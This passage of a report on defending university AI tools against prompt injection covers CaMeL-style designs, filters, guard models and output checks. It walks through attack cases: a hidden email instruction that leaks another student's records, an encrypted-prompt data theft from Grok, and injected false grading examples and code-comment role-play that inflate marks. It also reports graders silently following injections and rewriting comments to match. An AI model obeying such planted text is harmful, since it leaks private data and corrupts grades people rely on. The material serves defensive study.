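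The tasks are lost mostly because the agent plans first. If a user asks an agent to do whatever an email requests, the plan depends on the email. *Trident* tested 45 tasks, nearly all of this kind, and CaMeL with GPT-4.1 finished 116 of 1,215 runs. In 574 runs, the policy blocked a harmless action because the action depended on untrusted data. In another 377, the reader failed to extract what the program needed.

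*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies three other gaps in CaMeL. CaMeL treats the user's first request as trusted, even though it may contain text pasted from somewhere else. It doesn't stop an injection from distorting the output. Information can also leak through side channels, such as how long a step takes.

Another weakness is that attackers can forge data fields. Untrusted text can imitate the layout of a tool's result so that the model mistakes part of it for something trusted, such as the sender's name. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), these attacks succeeded 23.1% of the time against CaMeL's normal mode and never against its strict mode. Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. Frequent requests for confirmation could frustrate users, according to TechSpot, and users may then go back to approving them out of habit.

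Newer designs recover some of the lost tasks. Trident's planner can ask the reader short questions with fixed answers and revise its plan. Trident completed 68.0% of AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4.1 and 79.4% with Sonnet 4.5. With GPT-4.1, each task cost about 12 cents, ten times as much as with the undefended agent, and the user had to approve roughly one action for every two tasks under attack.

A university can't add any of these defenses to a finished product. Willison complains that neither the design patterns nor CaMeL helps end users, because only developers can apply them. Universities that build their own tools can apply them, however, and some campus jobs are narrow enough for a simple version.

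### An advising assistant, before and after

In a hypothetical advising office, an assistant reads student email, looks up records and books appointments. One model originally did all of this through the adviser's account, but a redesign divides the work.

| Step | Original design | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the student | The model works it out from the email | Code takes the student number from the signed-in account that sent the email |
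| Read the email | The model that holds all the tools reads it | A reader with no tools sees this one email and fills in a two-field form |
| Decide what to do | The same model decides, with the email in its input | A planner sees the adviser's request and the form, never the email |
| Look up records | Any student the adviser can open | Code fetches this student's programme and any hold on the account |
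| Use the calendar | The model sees and changes every entry | The planner sees free times and can change only this student's appointment |
| Reply | The model writes freely to any address | Code fills in a template and sends it to the address on record |

The form's first field gives the type of request: book, move, cancel, question or unclear. The second gives a weekday or no preference. Questions and unclear requests go to the adviser, as does any email that doesn't come from a signed-in student account.

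Suppose a student writes to move a Thursday appointment. The message has an instruction, in pale type below the signature, for any AI assistant to look up another named student, include that student's academic standing and the adviser's notes in the reply, and cancel that student's next appointment.

In the original design, the adviser asks the assistant to handle the morning's appointment requests, and the whole email enters the model's input. If the injection works, the model searches for the other student, which the records system allows because the adviser has the right to look, and the notes are added to the input. The model then cancels the other student's appointment, moves the sender's, and sends a polite confirmation with the notes underneath. Blocking images and outside links would not prevent this, because the data leaves in an ordinary email to a university address. The adviser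 sees only that the assistant has dealt with the morning's mail.

In the redesign, the code identifies the sender before any model reads the message. Even if the injection again takes over the reader completely, the reader can't reveal any notes because it has no access to records. If it outputs the other student's name, the name doesn't fit either field, so the code marks the request unclear and sends it to the adviser. If it returns "cancel", the planner can cancel only the sender's own appointment. The reply template has space for a date, a time and a room.

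With five request types and six options for the day, the reader can return only 30 different forms, whatever an attacker writes in the email. *Trident* measures the attacker's influence in bits. A field with n possible values carries log₂ n bits, so the whole form carries log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. Adding a choice of morning, afternoon or either would increase this to 90 forms and about 6.5 bits, but none of the extra forms could name another student.

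This design is less convenient. A student who can meet "any afternoon except when I have my chemistry lab" will probably have to wait for a person to answer. The office may not need a planner model, since ordinary code could handle 30 forms. A web page with two menus would collect the same information without any model reading the request. The reader model is useful mainly because students will keep sending emails anyway.

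Advisers will also want summaries of the emails they receive, and a summary can't be chosen from a short list. The office can have a separate reader write it from that one email, show it to the adviser as plain text with no images or links, and keep it away from the planner. An injection then can't use the summary to steal a record or move an appointment, but it can make the summary false. The summary might state that the department has already agreed to waive a prerequisite, and the adviser might enter the waiver. *Trident* acknowledges that its own design doesn't stop a misleading summary, because the software has no tool call to check.

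A student could also lie about the waiver in the email, but an adviser who reads the email knows that the claim comes from the student. In the assistant's summary, the same claim may look like an established fact. The office should display the original email beside the summary and have advisers confirm any waiver with the department before they enter it.

Omissions are harder to catch. A student might paste someone else's message into an email without knowing it contains an injection, and the assistant's summary might then leave out the student's remark about being unable to pay the rent. No access rule prevents that, so advisers still have to read the emails the assistant passes to them.

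## Marking and filtering what enters and leaves the model

Even the redesigned advising office has a model that reads whole emails, and universities often can't redesign the products they buy. In both cases, filters can remove or flag some injections before the model reads them and stop some harmful replies afterwards.

Microsoft (2025) distinguishes defences that guarantee a particular attack will fail from those that only make it less likely to succeed. An access check in ordinary code can give such a guarantee. Because a filter that tries to recognise injections can't, it should supplement limits on access and actions, not replace them.

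A university can add any of the filters below to a tool it builds, but for a product it buys, it mostly has to ask the supplier which filters are running.

### Word patterns

The filter that takes the least compute is a list of word patterns, which are phrases with gaps in them. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a programming tutor with 30 of them. One blocks any message in which "give" comes before "full" and "solution", whatever words come between them. A student who asks for a hint doesn't trigger it.

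Patterns take a fraction of a millisecond to run, and staff can see why one blocked a message. But they match wording, and an attacker can word the same request in many ways.

For *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Munirathinam, who develops an open-source filter called prompt-shield, tested the filter's word patterns on 8,276 attacks from three published collections that were not used to design them. The patterns caught 63% overall. They caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to drop its instructions and about 99% of attempts to extract data, which tend to contain telltale details such as web addresses. But they caught only about 37% of subtle indirect injections, which read like ordinary requests. EchoLeak's email, with its polite instructions to a human recipient, was an attack of this sort.

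Looser matching catches more attacks but also flags more harmless messages. Munirathinam added a detector that also accepts synonyms and near matches. On a test set made up mostly of reworded attacks, the share caught rose from 1 in 60 to 14 in 60. On 339 harmless messages chosen for their attack-like vocabulary, the number wrongly flagged rose from 3 to 13. Requests like asking to see the instructions for a chemistry demonstration can trigger the detector, and a university gets many of those.

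### Hidden text

Attackers can hide an injection from human readers by using white text on a white page or characters that don't print. Ordinary code can delete non-printing characters, compare the colour of text with its background, and drop type too small to read.

The checks on colour and size have to run on the original file, because text extraction removes both, as it did in the financial aid case.

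Deleting everything invisible would also remove legitimate content, such as a non-printing character used in Persian spelling and the image descriptions that blind readers rely on. A filter therefore needs exceptions. It should also tell the user when it removes something, since a financial aid officer, for example, would want to know that a letter contained hidden text.

Injections don't have to be hidden, though. Microsoft notes that even a plain text file can contain one. Removing hidden text forces the attacker to write where a person might notice. That is some deterrent in an essay or reference letter, but very little in an email that nobody opens.

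### Marking untrusted text

Developers can also leave the untrusted text in place and mark it. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, tested three ways of doing this on OpenAI models:

- Delimiting puts a marker before and after the untrusted text.
- Datamarking puts a special character between all the words, so that the mark runs through the whole text.
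- Encoding converts the text to a code such as base64, which looks like a jumble of letters and digits but which capable models can read.

In each version, the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text.

Hines and colleagues tested defences on 1,000 synthetic documents containing injections that told the model to reply with a single keyword. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, a warning in the system prompt alone made almost no difference. Adding delimiters roughly halved the attack success rate from around 60%. When the task was to summarise a document, datamarking reduced the rate to 3.1% and encoding reduced it to zero.

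Datamarking did not reduce the model's accuracy on four standard language tests, though it may not suit text such as program code. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo much less accurate but had little effect on GPT-4's accuracy. Hines and colleagues therefore recommended using at least datamarking, and using encoding only with the most capable models. They advised against relying on delimiters, because an attacker who learns the delimiter can copy it. Microsoft now describes delimiters as random text, which is harder to guess.

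Those results come from 2023 models and one rather blunt kind of attack. In *MINE*, Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026) tested delimiters on three newer open models against five kinds of attack. On short texts, the attacks succeeded 57% to 74% of the time on average with delimiters, and 70% to 87% with no defence. Text that imitated the turns of a conversation succeeded about 97% of the time against Llama 3.1 70B, with or without delimiters. Attackers can also adjust to a defence. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that small changes to an attack could defeat many defences that had done well against a fixed set of attacks.

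Marking is still worth using because it takes little effort to add. Microsoft offers spotlighting as part of Prompt Shields, its filtering service for developers, so a university that builds on it doesn't have to write its own marking code.

### Guard models

A guard model can catch an attack whose wording isn't on any list of known attack phrases. Microsoft trained the guard model in Prompt Shields on known injection techniques in several languages and keeps updating it. When the model flags a text, the application determines whether to block it or respond in another way.

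Some guard models, such as Meta's Prompt Guard with about 86 million parameters, are small enough to run on a university's own machines. Prompt Guard gives each text a score, and the software blocks texts that score above a threshold the developer chooses. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless messages. NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA, can instead have a large language model judge each message, which is slower and costs money for every query.

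Guard models tend to do best on attacks like those in their training data, so a supplier's accuracy figures should be read with some caution. Munirathinam mentions a recent model with a false positive rate of 0.5%, measured on messages from the same collection as its training data. In Munirathinam's own work, a detector that looks for sudden changes in writing style scored perfectly on a test set Munirathinam had built, then caught none of the 30 reworded attacks in a new set.

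Filters can also mistake honest questions about prompt injection for attacks, because both use the same vocabulary. Students in a computer security course will ask such questions every week, and a guard model that screens exam answers before an AI grades them could flag the best students' answers.

A defense can also keep the attack success rate low while damaging the tool's normal work. Phan and colleagues tested a trained detector that finds and removes injected text. No attack got past it, but under one conversational style of attack, the protected models answered only 4% to 18% of short-text questions correctly. The detector had probably removed the passages containing the answers.

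### Five set-ups for a programming tutor

Maiorano's test of a tutor that helps students in Brazil with programming exercises is the closest thing to a campus trial of these filters. The attacker is a student who wants the complete solution. The test contained 369 attacks and 111 harmless queries in English and Portuguese, all synthetic. The attacks included claims that the tutor had a new role, requests for its hidden instructions, and requests disguised by encoding. All the attacks were direct injections, so the results don't apply to a mail assistant that reads strangers' messages.

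Maiorano's own pipeline had four layers: the word patterns, delimiters around student code, checks on the structure of the tutor's output, and a monitor for students who make repeated attempts. The monitor blocked nothing because the test consisted of single queries.

| Defence | Attacks let through | Harmless queries blocked | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | None |
| Word patterns only | 69.65% | 0% | 0.03 milliseconds |
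| Layered pipeline | 46.34% | 0% | 2.5 milliseconds |
| Prompt Guard | 38.48% | 3.60% | 74 milliseconds |
| NeMo Guardrails | 0% | 16.22% | 1.5 seconds |

Maiorano sent the 171 attacks that had passed the layered pipeline to a tutor running on GPT-4.1, and none produced a solution. The model provider's own content filter rejected 71 of them, and the tutor refused or redirected the other 100 without giving any code. Maiorano doesn't report the same check for the 198 attacks that the pipeline blocked. The tutor might have refused those too, so the test doesn't show that the pipeline stopped the tutor from revealing any solutions.

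The pipeline also let through far more attacks in Portuguese (73.5%) than in English (25.1%), a difference its average doesn't show. It stopped every English attack that gave the tutor a new role and none of the Portuguese ones, mainly because the patterns covered Portuguese poorly. Some Portuguese attacks passed because of an accent on a letter. A bilingual student could find this gap quickly, so a university should test its filters in the languages its students write.

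### The same filters over a week

In Maiorano's test, 77% of queries were attacks. On a real tutor, nearly all queries are presumably harmless, so false positives matter far more. If students send 10,000 queries a week and 100 are attacks, the number of harmless queries blocked each week is 9,900 multiplied by the false positive rate.

| Defence | Attacks blocked | Attacks let through | Harmless queries blocked | Share of blocked queries that are attacks |
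|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layered pipeline | 54 | 46 | 0 in the best case, about 264 in a bad one | 100% to 17% |
| Prompt Guard | 62 | 38 | 356 | 15% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 100 | 0 | 1,606 | 6% |

In the test, 95% of the queries that NeMo Guardrails blocked were attacks. With the same error rates and a much smaller share of attacks, the filter would still catch every attack, but about 16 of every 17 students it blocked would have done nothing wrong. An instructor who treated each block as evidence of cheating would then be wrong most of the time.

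The range for the layered pipeline comes from the small test, in which it blocked none of 111 harmless queries. If the true false positive rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)¹¹¹, which is still 5% when p is about 2.7%. The result is therefore compatible with any rate up to roughly that level. At 2.67%, Maiorano's upper limit, the pipeline would block about 264 harmless queries a week. The other rates are uncertain too. Maiorano's 95% range for NeMo Guardrails is 9% to 23%, or roughly 900 to 2,300 harmless queries a week.

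These errors may affect some users more than others. NeMo Guardrails blocked 6 of the 21 harmless queries written as if by a curious beginner, but only 1 of the 22 assigned to an expert tester. The samples are tiny, but a filter that mostly blocks beginners would be a poor choice for a tutoring tool.

Changing the settings helped a great deal. With a more permissive setting, NeMo Guardrails let through 2.4% of attacks and blocked none of the 111 harmless queries. Prompt Guard with a slightly higher threshold let through 40.7% and also blocked none. Both did better than the layered pipeline, which Maiorano favours for its speed and low cost. Prompt Guard adds 74 milliseconds, which a student is unlikely to notice. NeMo Guardrails adds a noticeable delay of a second or more, and in its standard setting it cost $12.50 per thousand queries, or $125 for the week in this example. Maiorano measured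 all the settings on the same queries, so the best result may be partly luck. A university should test its chosen setting on a few thousand of its own past queries before turning it on.

It can also make each mistake less harmful. When Maiorano's tutor blocks a query, it explains that the query seems to ask for a full solution and offers to work through the problem in steps. A student blocked by mistake loses a few seconds and can rephrase, which is much better than facing an accusation or a locked account.

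### Keeping only the relevant passages

Phan and colleagues propose MINE, a filter that keeps only the passages of retrieved documents that are relevant to the user's question. This relies on the assumption that an injection is usually about something else, and the filter does not check for attacks directly.

Like many retrieval systems, MINE splits the text into short passages and represents their meanings as numbers. It then looks for the group of passages with the highest score:

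score = −½ log(1 − s²) − αV

Here s measures how close the group's average meaning is to the question, and V measures how widely the passages are scattered around that average. The score rises as the group gets closer to the question and falls as the passages become more scattered. The constant α, set at 0.4, controls how much scatter counts. With the smallest model Phan and colleagues tested, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when they left scatter out of the score and 0.5% when they included it.

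MINE needs no examples of attacks and no extra call to a language model. On clean short texts, it lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B only from 92.5% to 92.2%.

Phan and colleagues also tested MINE with an adaptive attack, meaning one revised to counter the defence. The attacker knew the algorithm and all its settings, and planted two injections on the document's own topic, one near each end. On short texts, 4.76% of these attacks succeeded against Llama 3.1 70B. On long texts, averaging about 4,000 words, 23.20% succeeded and the model answered only 65.13% of questions correctly. Without any defence, at least 90% of the attacks succeeded on both short and long texts. MINE therefore helps considerably even against a well-informed attacker, but the success rate on long texts, between one in four and one in five, is far too high for a tool that can open student records.

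The method also suits some campus jobs better than others. Phan and colleagues warn that it may fail to separate an injection from genuine content in code or tables, which rules out many programming assignments and spreadsheets. It also has little basis for filtering when the request is to summarise a whole letter, because every passage is relevant. Attackers can also write injections that are relevant to the request. If the financial aid officer asked whether the applicant's file was complete, a planted line saying it was complete would be the most relevant sentence in the letter.

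### Encrypted instructions

All these filters depend on readable text. Rony Utevsky, a researcher at the security company Adversa AI, found a way to bypass AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts, according to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026).

Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), published on 20 August, describes a demonstration on the live version of Grok, xAI's assistant. The user asked for a summary of a web page that contained encrypted instructions. Grok decrypted the instructions with its code-execution tool, followed them, and sent the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and conversation history to an outside server. The user didn't have to click anything and saw no warning.

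A filter that inspects incoming text doesn't run programs on it, so it would have found only meaningless characters. The instructions became readable later, when Grok ran code that output them. Adversa AI argues that models are more likely to follow such output than the same words on a web page. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models track the source of text poorly.

Adversa AI reported the flaw to xAI on 3 June 2026 and could still reproduce the attack on 19 August. xAI had acknowledged the report but had not said when it would fix the problem. The researchers used the technique to jailbreak Google's Gemini. Arntz (2026), in *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more*, reports that Gemini has improved but that the flaw is not fully fixed.

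One remedy is to filter both the original page and everything a tool returns to the model, including the output of code. Adversa AI, which sells protection for agents, says its product stopped the attack on a test agent as soon as the decrypted text appeared. A simpler remedy is to turn off code execution in assistants that read outside pages, since few people in a registry need it. Blocking all encrypted text is less sensible because it would also stop coursework on cryptography. Adversa AI recommends treating such text only as a reason for review.

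### Checking replies in ordinary code

A filter can also check the model's reply before anyone receives it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) compared this approach with the usual alternatives in a laboratory test. The researchers work at the University of Michigan and at Swept AI, a company that sells AI testing.

The researchers put three secrets, including a login token, in the system prompt of a chatbot running on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. A second AI system tried to extract the secrets by sending ten attacks per round, scoring the replies, and developing the most successful attacks further in the next round. It made more than 20,000 attacks across nine configurations.

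| Defence | Round in which nearly everything leaked |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Word patterns and a guard model on incoming messages | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Tags around the user's text | 84 |
| A stated ranking of instructions | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| All of the above defences together | Never in 500 rounds, but with minor leaks |
| Output filter alone | Never, with no leaks |
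| Output filter with all the other defences | Never, with no leaks |

The output filter was a few lines of ordinary code that blocked any reply containing pieces of the system prompt. Deep and colleagues reran both configurations that included it three times each and report no leaks in 15,000 attacks. (Six runs of 5,000 attacks would make 30,000, so the published total may be per configuration.) The filter worked because it ignored how the attacker had phrased the request, so it could still detect a password in the reply after an attacker had persuaded the model to reveal it.

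The perfect score is partly due to how Deep and colleagues measured leaks. Both the filter and the scoring looked for exact matches with the system prompt. If the model had spelled out a password letter by letter or encoded it, the filter would have let it through and the scoring would have counted no leak. They acknowledge that both would miss encoded or reworded secrets. Their result shows that the filter stops exact copies, which is useful, but not that it stops all leaks.

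The headline result also understates how well the combined defences worked without an output filter. Only 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked anything, and the scores were too low for any of those leaks to have included a secret. At most, they exposed the bot's name or fragments of its instructions.

Deep and colleagues' most useful advice may be to keep secrets out of the prompt. An AI tutor doesn't need a database password in its instructions, because ordinary code can hold the password and connect to the database.

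However, some material has to be in the model's input, and most of it is harder to detect in a reply than a password. An AI tutor might need the reference solution to mark a student's attempt. If an attacker gets the tutor to rename the variables and reorder a few lines, the reply contains the whole solution, but a filter that looks for an exact match will miss it. Blocking any reply with more than five lines of code would work better, though it would also block some legitimate examples.

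Student data is even harder to filter. Code can search for a password because it is a fixed string that should never appear in a reply, but a student's circumstances can be worded in any number of ways. "Failed statistics twice" and "is on a third attempt at the first-year methods course" may reveal the same fact, and neither is on a list of forbidden phrases. An assistant for advisers also has to mention grades and holds routinely. Whether a sentence is a correct answer or a breach of privacy can depend on who receives it, so the filter has to check the recipient.

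A guard model could look for paraphrases, but it would bring back the false positives and the missed attacks. Ordinary code can handle part of the problem if it checks the recipient as well as the words. Before the assistant sends a message to a student, the code can look for any student number or email address that belongs to someone else, and hold the message if it finds one. Names are less reliable because many students share them. The check would still miss a message that identifies someone without a name or number, such as one telling a student that the person who had the appointment before theirs has been suspended.

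## Protecting AI grading from instructions in student work

Grading is one of the hardest jobs to protect from prompt injection. A mail assistant can often work without reading outside mail, but a grader has to read the essay. A relevance filter like MINE helps little, since a claim that the answer deserves full marks is relevant to grading it. Checking the output is also difficult because an inflated mark looks like any other mark.

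The student also benefits directly, without having to steal data or find a way to send it out, because the inflated mark enters the gradebook as usual.

### Thirty questions, five graders and three kinds of attack

Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important You should give me full credits!*, tested this attack in a laboratory at Michigan State University. They used 30 questions, each with 100 real student answers, from four sources: a college course on artificial intelligence, short essays from grades 7 to 10, school chemistry classes, and school general science classes. Five models graded the answers against a rubric, with and without an injection.

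The imagined attacker is a student who submits once and knows neither the questions nor the rubric in advance, so the same injection has to work on every question. Li and colleagues tried three kinds:

- Direct commands are short texts written by hand. They might claim that the rubric has changed, replace the question with a trivial one, or tell the grader to act as a lenient teacher.
- Machine-refined attacks come from a separate model, which writes an injection, sees what marks it earns on practice questions, and tries to improve it.
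- False examples are 32 invented gradings that award full marks with a confident explanation, even for a blank answer. They contain no command. Teachers often give an AI grader real examples to show it how strict to be, and the attack imitates these.

The average attack success rate was 56.9%. Direct commands raised the mark every time when the grader was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best. Commands and machine-refined attacks succeeded against it less than 10% of the time, and on some question sets they slightly lowered the average mark it gave. But the false examples also succeeded against Claude, 72% of the time on one question set. This may be because Claude has learned to recognise orders to ignore a rubric, and the false examples contain no orders.

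### Warnings and a guard model

The simplest defence was a warning in the grading prompt. Li and colleagues wrote several versions. Some told the model to treat the answer as untrusted, while others listed common tricks or restated the official rubric at the end. The warnings changed the marks of honest answers by less than 1%, so there is little reason to leave them out. They made direct commands and false examples less successful, but the success rate mostly stayed above 30% for every model except Claude.

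A warning probably works better before the student's answer than after it. In one small model, a warning placed before the answer reduced the model's attention to an injected command by 54.5%, while two warnings placed after the answer reduced it by about 28% and 32%.

PIGuard, a guard model that screens answers before grading, did much better. The table shows how often the false examples succeeded against each defence.

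| Grader | Warning in the prompt | PIGuard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 72.8% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.3% | 23.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 84.4% | 16.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.7% | 18.2% |

PIGuard detected 94% of the direct commands but only 78% of the false examples. On the general science questions, it detected about half of the false examples.

The PIGuard figures also depend on a generous assumption. Whenever PIGuard flagged an answer, Li and colleagues gave it the mark it had received without the injection. A university doesn't have that mark, so it would have to remove the injection cleanly and grade the answer again, or have a person mark it.

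### When a higher mark counts as success

Li and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the mark rose at all. But a model doesn't always give the same answer the same mark, so some marks would have risen without an attack. If two gradings of an unaltered answer agree with probability q, and any difference is equally likely to be a rise or a fall, the second mark is higher with probability (1 − q)/2. For a grader that repeats its mark 60% of the time, an attack that has no effect will therefore appear to succeed 20% of the time.

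Something similar probably happened with GPT-5-mini. Machine-refined attacks were counted as successful on roughly 20% to 30% of answers, but the average mark rose by no more than 3% of the scale. When the prompt included a warning, the success rate rose to 40.7%, which suggests that it reflected more than the effect of the attack.

The average gain is therefore more informative than the success rate. With only a warning as defence, false examples raised marks by 12% to 40% of the scale, depending on the model, which is far too much to be ordinary variation. With PIGuard, the gain was 4% to 8.5%. The attack therefore has a real effect, but the 56.9% figure probably overstates how often it changed a mark.

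Models released since these tests may resist the same attacks better, but their scores still vary from one grading to the next. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports on a University of Auckland study in which AI models repeatedly reviewed conference papers. GPT-6 Sol, the most consistent model, gave the same score in all ten reviews for only 56.5% of papers.

### Why other experiments disagree

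Other laboratory tests have found anything from almost no effect to success every time, partly because the attacks were worded differently. Wanjura and colleagues, who used a control group and repeated each grading ten times, tested only plain commands to award full marks. These raised scores by an average of 2.6 percentage points on three frontier models, compared with nearly 20 points on the older GPT-4o mini. Gemini 3 Pro was an exception among the frontier models, with gains of more than 10 points when a long injection came at the beginning or middle of a long paper.

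In *When AI Is Fooled*, Milani, Franzoni and colleagues (2025) tested an injection they had tuned beforehand. It contained instructions to give a particular grade, write comments to match, and not mention the instruction. They tested it on six public chatbots in August 2025, using 32 real answers to one business exam question. When the chatbots graded answers one at a time, every attack reached its target, which was either a pass or a mark in the top quarter of the scale. Small random increases can't explain this result, though the sample is small and the models are now old.

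When a teacher uploaded the whole class's answers together, attacks aiming for a top mark succeeded only 9% to 63% of the time. Milani and colleagues' figures show smaller gains in batches, although they write that batch grading amplifies the bias. The chatbots also marked batches more generously even without an injection, and four of the six failed nobody.

The comments sometimes revealed the attack because they didn't match the mark. DeepSeek gave one weak answer 9 out of 12 while describing the answer's analysis as "critically underdeveloped". Copilot gave the same answer 3 without the injection and 9 with it, but its comments changed to fit the higher mark, so a teacher who read only the comments would have had no reason to doubt the mark.

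The position of the injection also affects how often it succeeds. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *GradingAttack*, tested seven small open models on answers written by other language models, mostly in school mathematics. Their role-play attack succeeded on average 38% to 49% of the time, depending on the question set. But they put the attack text at the end of the grading prompt, where a student normally can't write. When they put it next to the student's answer, the success rate on one question set fell from 49% to between 15% and 30%. The lower figures are more realistic for a university.

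Students can also hide injections in programming assignments, for example in code comments. In *How to Trick Your AI TA*, Sahoo, Majhi and colleagues (2025) tested six models on about 25,000 student programs and counted an attack as successful only if the mark was more than 15% too high. Even so, role-play attacks succeeded about 88% of the time on average. The threshold excludes small random rises, but they compared the attacked mark with the correct mark rather than with the model's own mark for the unaltered program. If a model would have marked a program that generously without the attack, the attack would still have been counted as a success.

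These experiments show that plain commands are weak against good models but other attacks can still work, so a grading procedure shouldn't depend on the model resisting attacks. They don't give a single success rate that a university could apply to its own grader.

### A grading procedure

A department that uses an AI tool to propose marks for essays should start by giving the tool only the text that a person can see. Software can turn each page into an image, read the text back from the image, and send that text to the tool. This removes most white or microscopic text. The software should also compare this version with the text extracted directly from the file, and send any essay with a suspicious difference to a member of staff.

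In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a similar comparison for job applications and also checked the size and colour of the type. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) is another detector for hidden instructions in documents. Reading text from images can garble formulas, so mathematical work may need to go to the grader as page images instead.

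This step will not remove visible injections. The software should therefore also enforce a word limit, because 32 false grading examples take up a lot of space.

The rubric, the model answer and any example gradings should come from staff files, not from the submission. Students sometimes copy the assignment brief into their cover page, and a grader that looks there for the rubric could pick up an altered one. The software should label the essay as student work and put a warning before it. It should also grade each essay in a new session so that an injection can't affect anyone else's mark. Ordinary code can then check that each mark is within the allowed range and the total is right.

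For programming assignments, the department should run tests on the code before any model reads it. *Evaluating Generative AI for CS1 Code Grading* (2025) proposes using a model only when a program fails its tests and may deserve partial credit. If the software also caps that credit, an instruction in a code comment can't earn full marks for a broken program.

A teacher should then mark a sample by hand without seeing the AI's marks. A random sample of 30 of the 300 essays would show whether the grader is generally too generous or too harsh, but it could easily miss individual attacks. If three essays contain injections, the sample has only about a 27% chance of including any of them. The teacher should also check the highest marks, marks just above a grade boundary, and any mark that doesn't fit its comments. For a final exam or dissertation, a person should mark everything. Milani and colleagues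 would limit AI graders to feedback and preliminary marking and leave the decision to teachers.

If the software flags an essay, a person should mark the visible work and ignore the AI's mark. Deciding whether the student cheated is a separate task and shouldn't delay an honest student's grade.

Students also need a way to appeal. The department should tell them beforehand that it uses an AI grader, give them the marks and comments for each part of the rubric, and have a teacher who hasn't seen the AI's mark reassess the work on request. The department still needs the hand-marked sample, because students are unlikely to appeal against marks that are too high.

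### Why a flag does not prove misconduct

If attacks are rare, most flags can be false, as with the filters for the programming tutor. The results from Li, Filippov and colleagues imply that PIGuard wrongly flagged about 1% of honest answers to the college course questions. Suppose a department grades 2,000 answers, 20 of which contain an injection. If PIGuard caught 78% of the injections, it would flag about 16 of them and about 20 honest answers, so more than half of the flagged answers would be honest.

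Finding real hidden text is stronger evidence, but the text may be there by accident. File conversion and document templates can leave invisible text behind, so Zhang and colleagues added a step to distinguish this from deliberate hiding. A student may also have pasted a passage from a website without noticing the hidden text in it, or copied an instruction that a teacher had hidden in the assignment.

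A reviewer for NeurIPS, a large AI conference, made this kind of mistake in 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), Sören Auer found hidden instructions in a paper and initially rejected it, thinking its authors had written them. He then found hidden instructions in a second paper. The conference organisers had added the instructions to catch reviewers who used AI.

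Before accusing a student, staff should look at the original file, read the hidden text itself, check any earlier drafts, and hear the student's explanation. They also shouldn't expect the AI grader to report an attack. Wanjura and colleagues found that frontier models mentioned the injection in only 1.4% of trials, even though they usually resisted it.

### Admissions files

Admissions offices face much the same problem, and their applicants have even more to gain. Gecker (2025) reports in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it* that Virginia Tech introduced an AI essay reader in 2025. A person and the AI each score an applicant's short essays on a 12-point scale, and a second person steps in if the two scores differ by more than two points. This is a good defence against injection because the human reader sees only the visible essay. An attack that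 raised the AI's score by one or two points could still go unnoticed.

AI summaries are harder to protect than AI scores because they can't be checked against a human reader's score. An admissions officer would have to read the original to find out that a summary was misleading. Gecker reports that Stony Brook University was testing AI summaries of essays and recommendation letters.

There appears to be no public count of injections in admissions files, but job applications give some idea of how common they might be. Zhang and colleagues examined 196,682 real résumés from a recruitment company and found hidden injections in about 1% of them. More than 90% of these injections contained no explicit instruction, but instead listed extra skills or invented experience for the software to find. Kingery (2026), in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, describes the whole 1%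 as containing hidden instructions, which overstates the frequency of commands to the AI at least tenfold. An admissions office that searched only for commands would miss most of this cheating. Comparing the visible and extracted text could catch both kinds.

### Research manuscripts

The best-known real attempts to manipulate an AI judge come from academic publishing. Schneier's *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers* reports that a news investigation in July 2025 found hidden instructions in 17 research papers whose lead authors came from 14 institutions. Lin's *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) counted 18 such papers, with instructions ranging from short demands for a positive review to detailed directions for the whole evaluation. The authors presumably hoped that reviewers would give the papers to a chatbot.

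It isn't clear that these attempts worked. In a small test of one of them, described in *Publish to Perish* (2025), the model mentioned the paper's weaknesses despite an instruction not to, and it gave a high rating with or without the hidden text. But Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) reports an experiment with simulated medical papers in which other hidden instructions sometimes increased recommendations to accept from none to nearly all.

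Lin found no hidden instructions in peer-reviewed publications as of July 2025, but there was at least one case by November 2026. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that a biomechanics journal published a paper containing a hidden prompt and that the publisher later retracted it. According to Tomorrow's Publisher, the authors confirmed that they had added the prompt to a revised version of the manuscript, so universities should check resubmitted work as well as first submissions.

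Conferences have responded with explicit rules. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) declared in 2025 that hiding a prompt to get a favourable review is misconduct, even though its reviewers weren't allowed to use AI to write reviews (quoted in Willison, 2025). In 2026, ICML listed prompt injection among the abuses for which it can reject all of an author's submissions. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) treats a hidden prompt as attempted collusion. If the prompt produces a favourable AI-written review, ICLR also holds the reviewer responsible.

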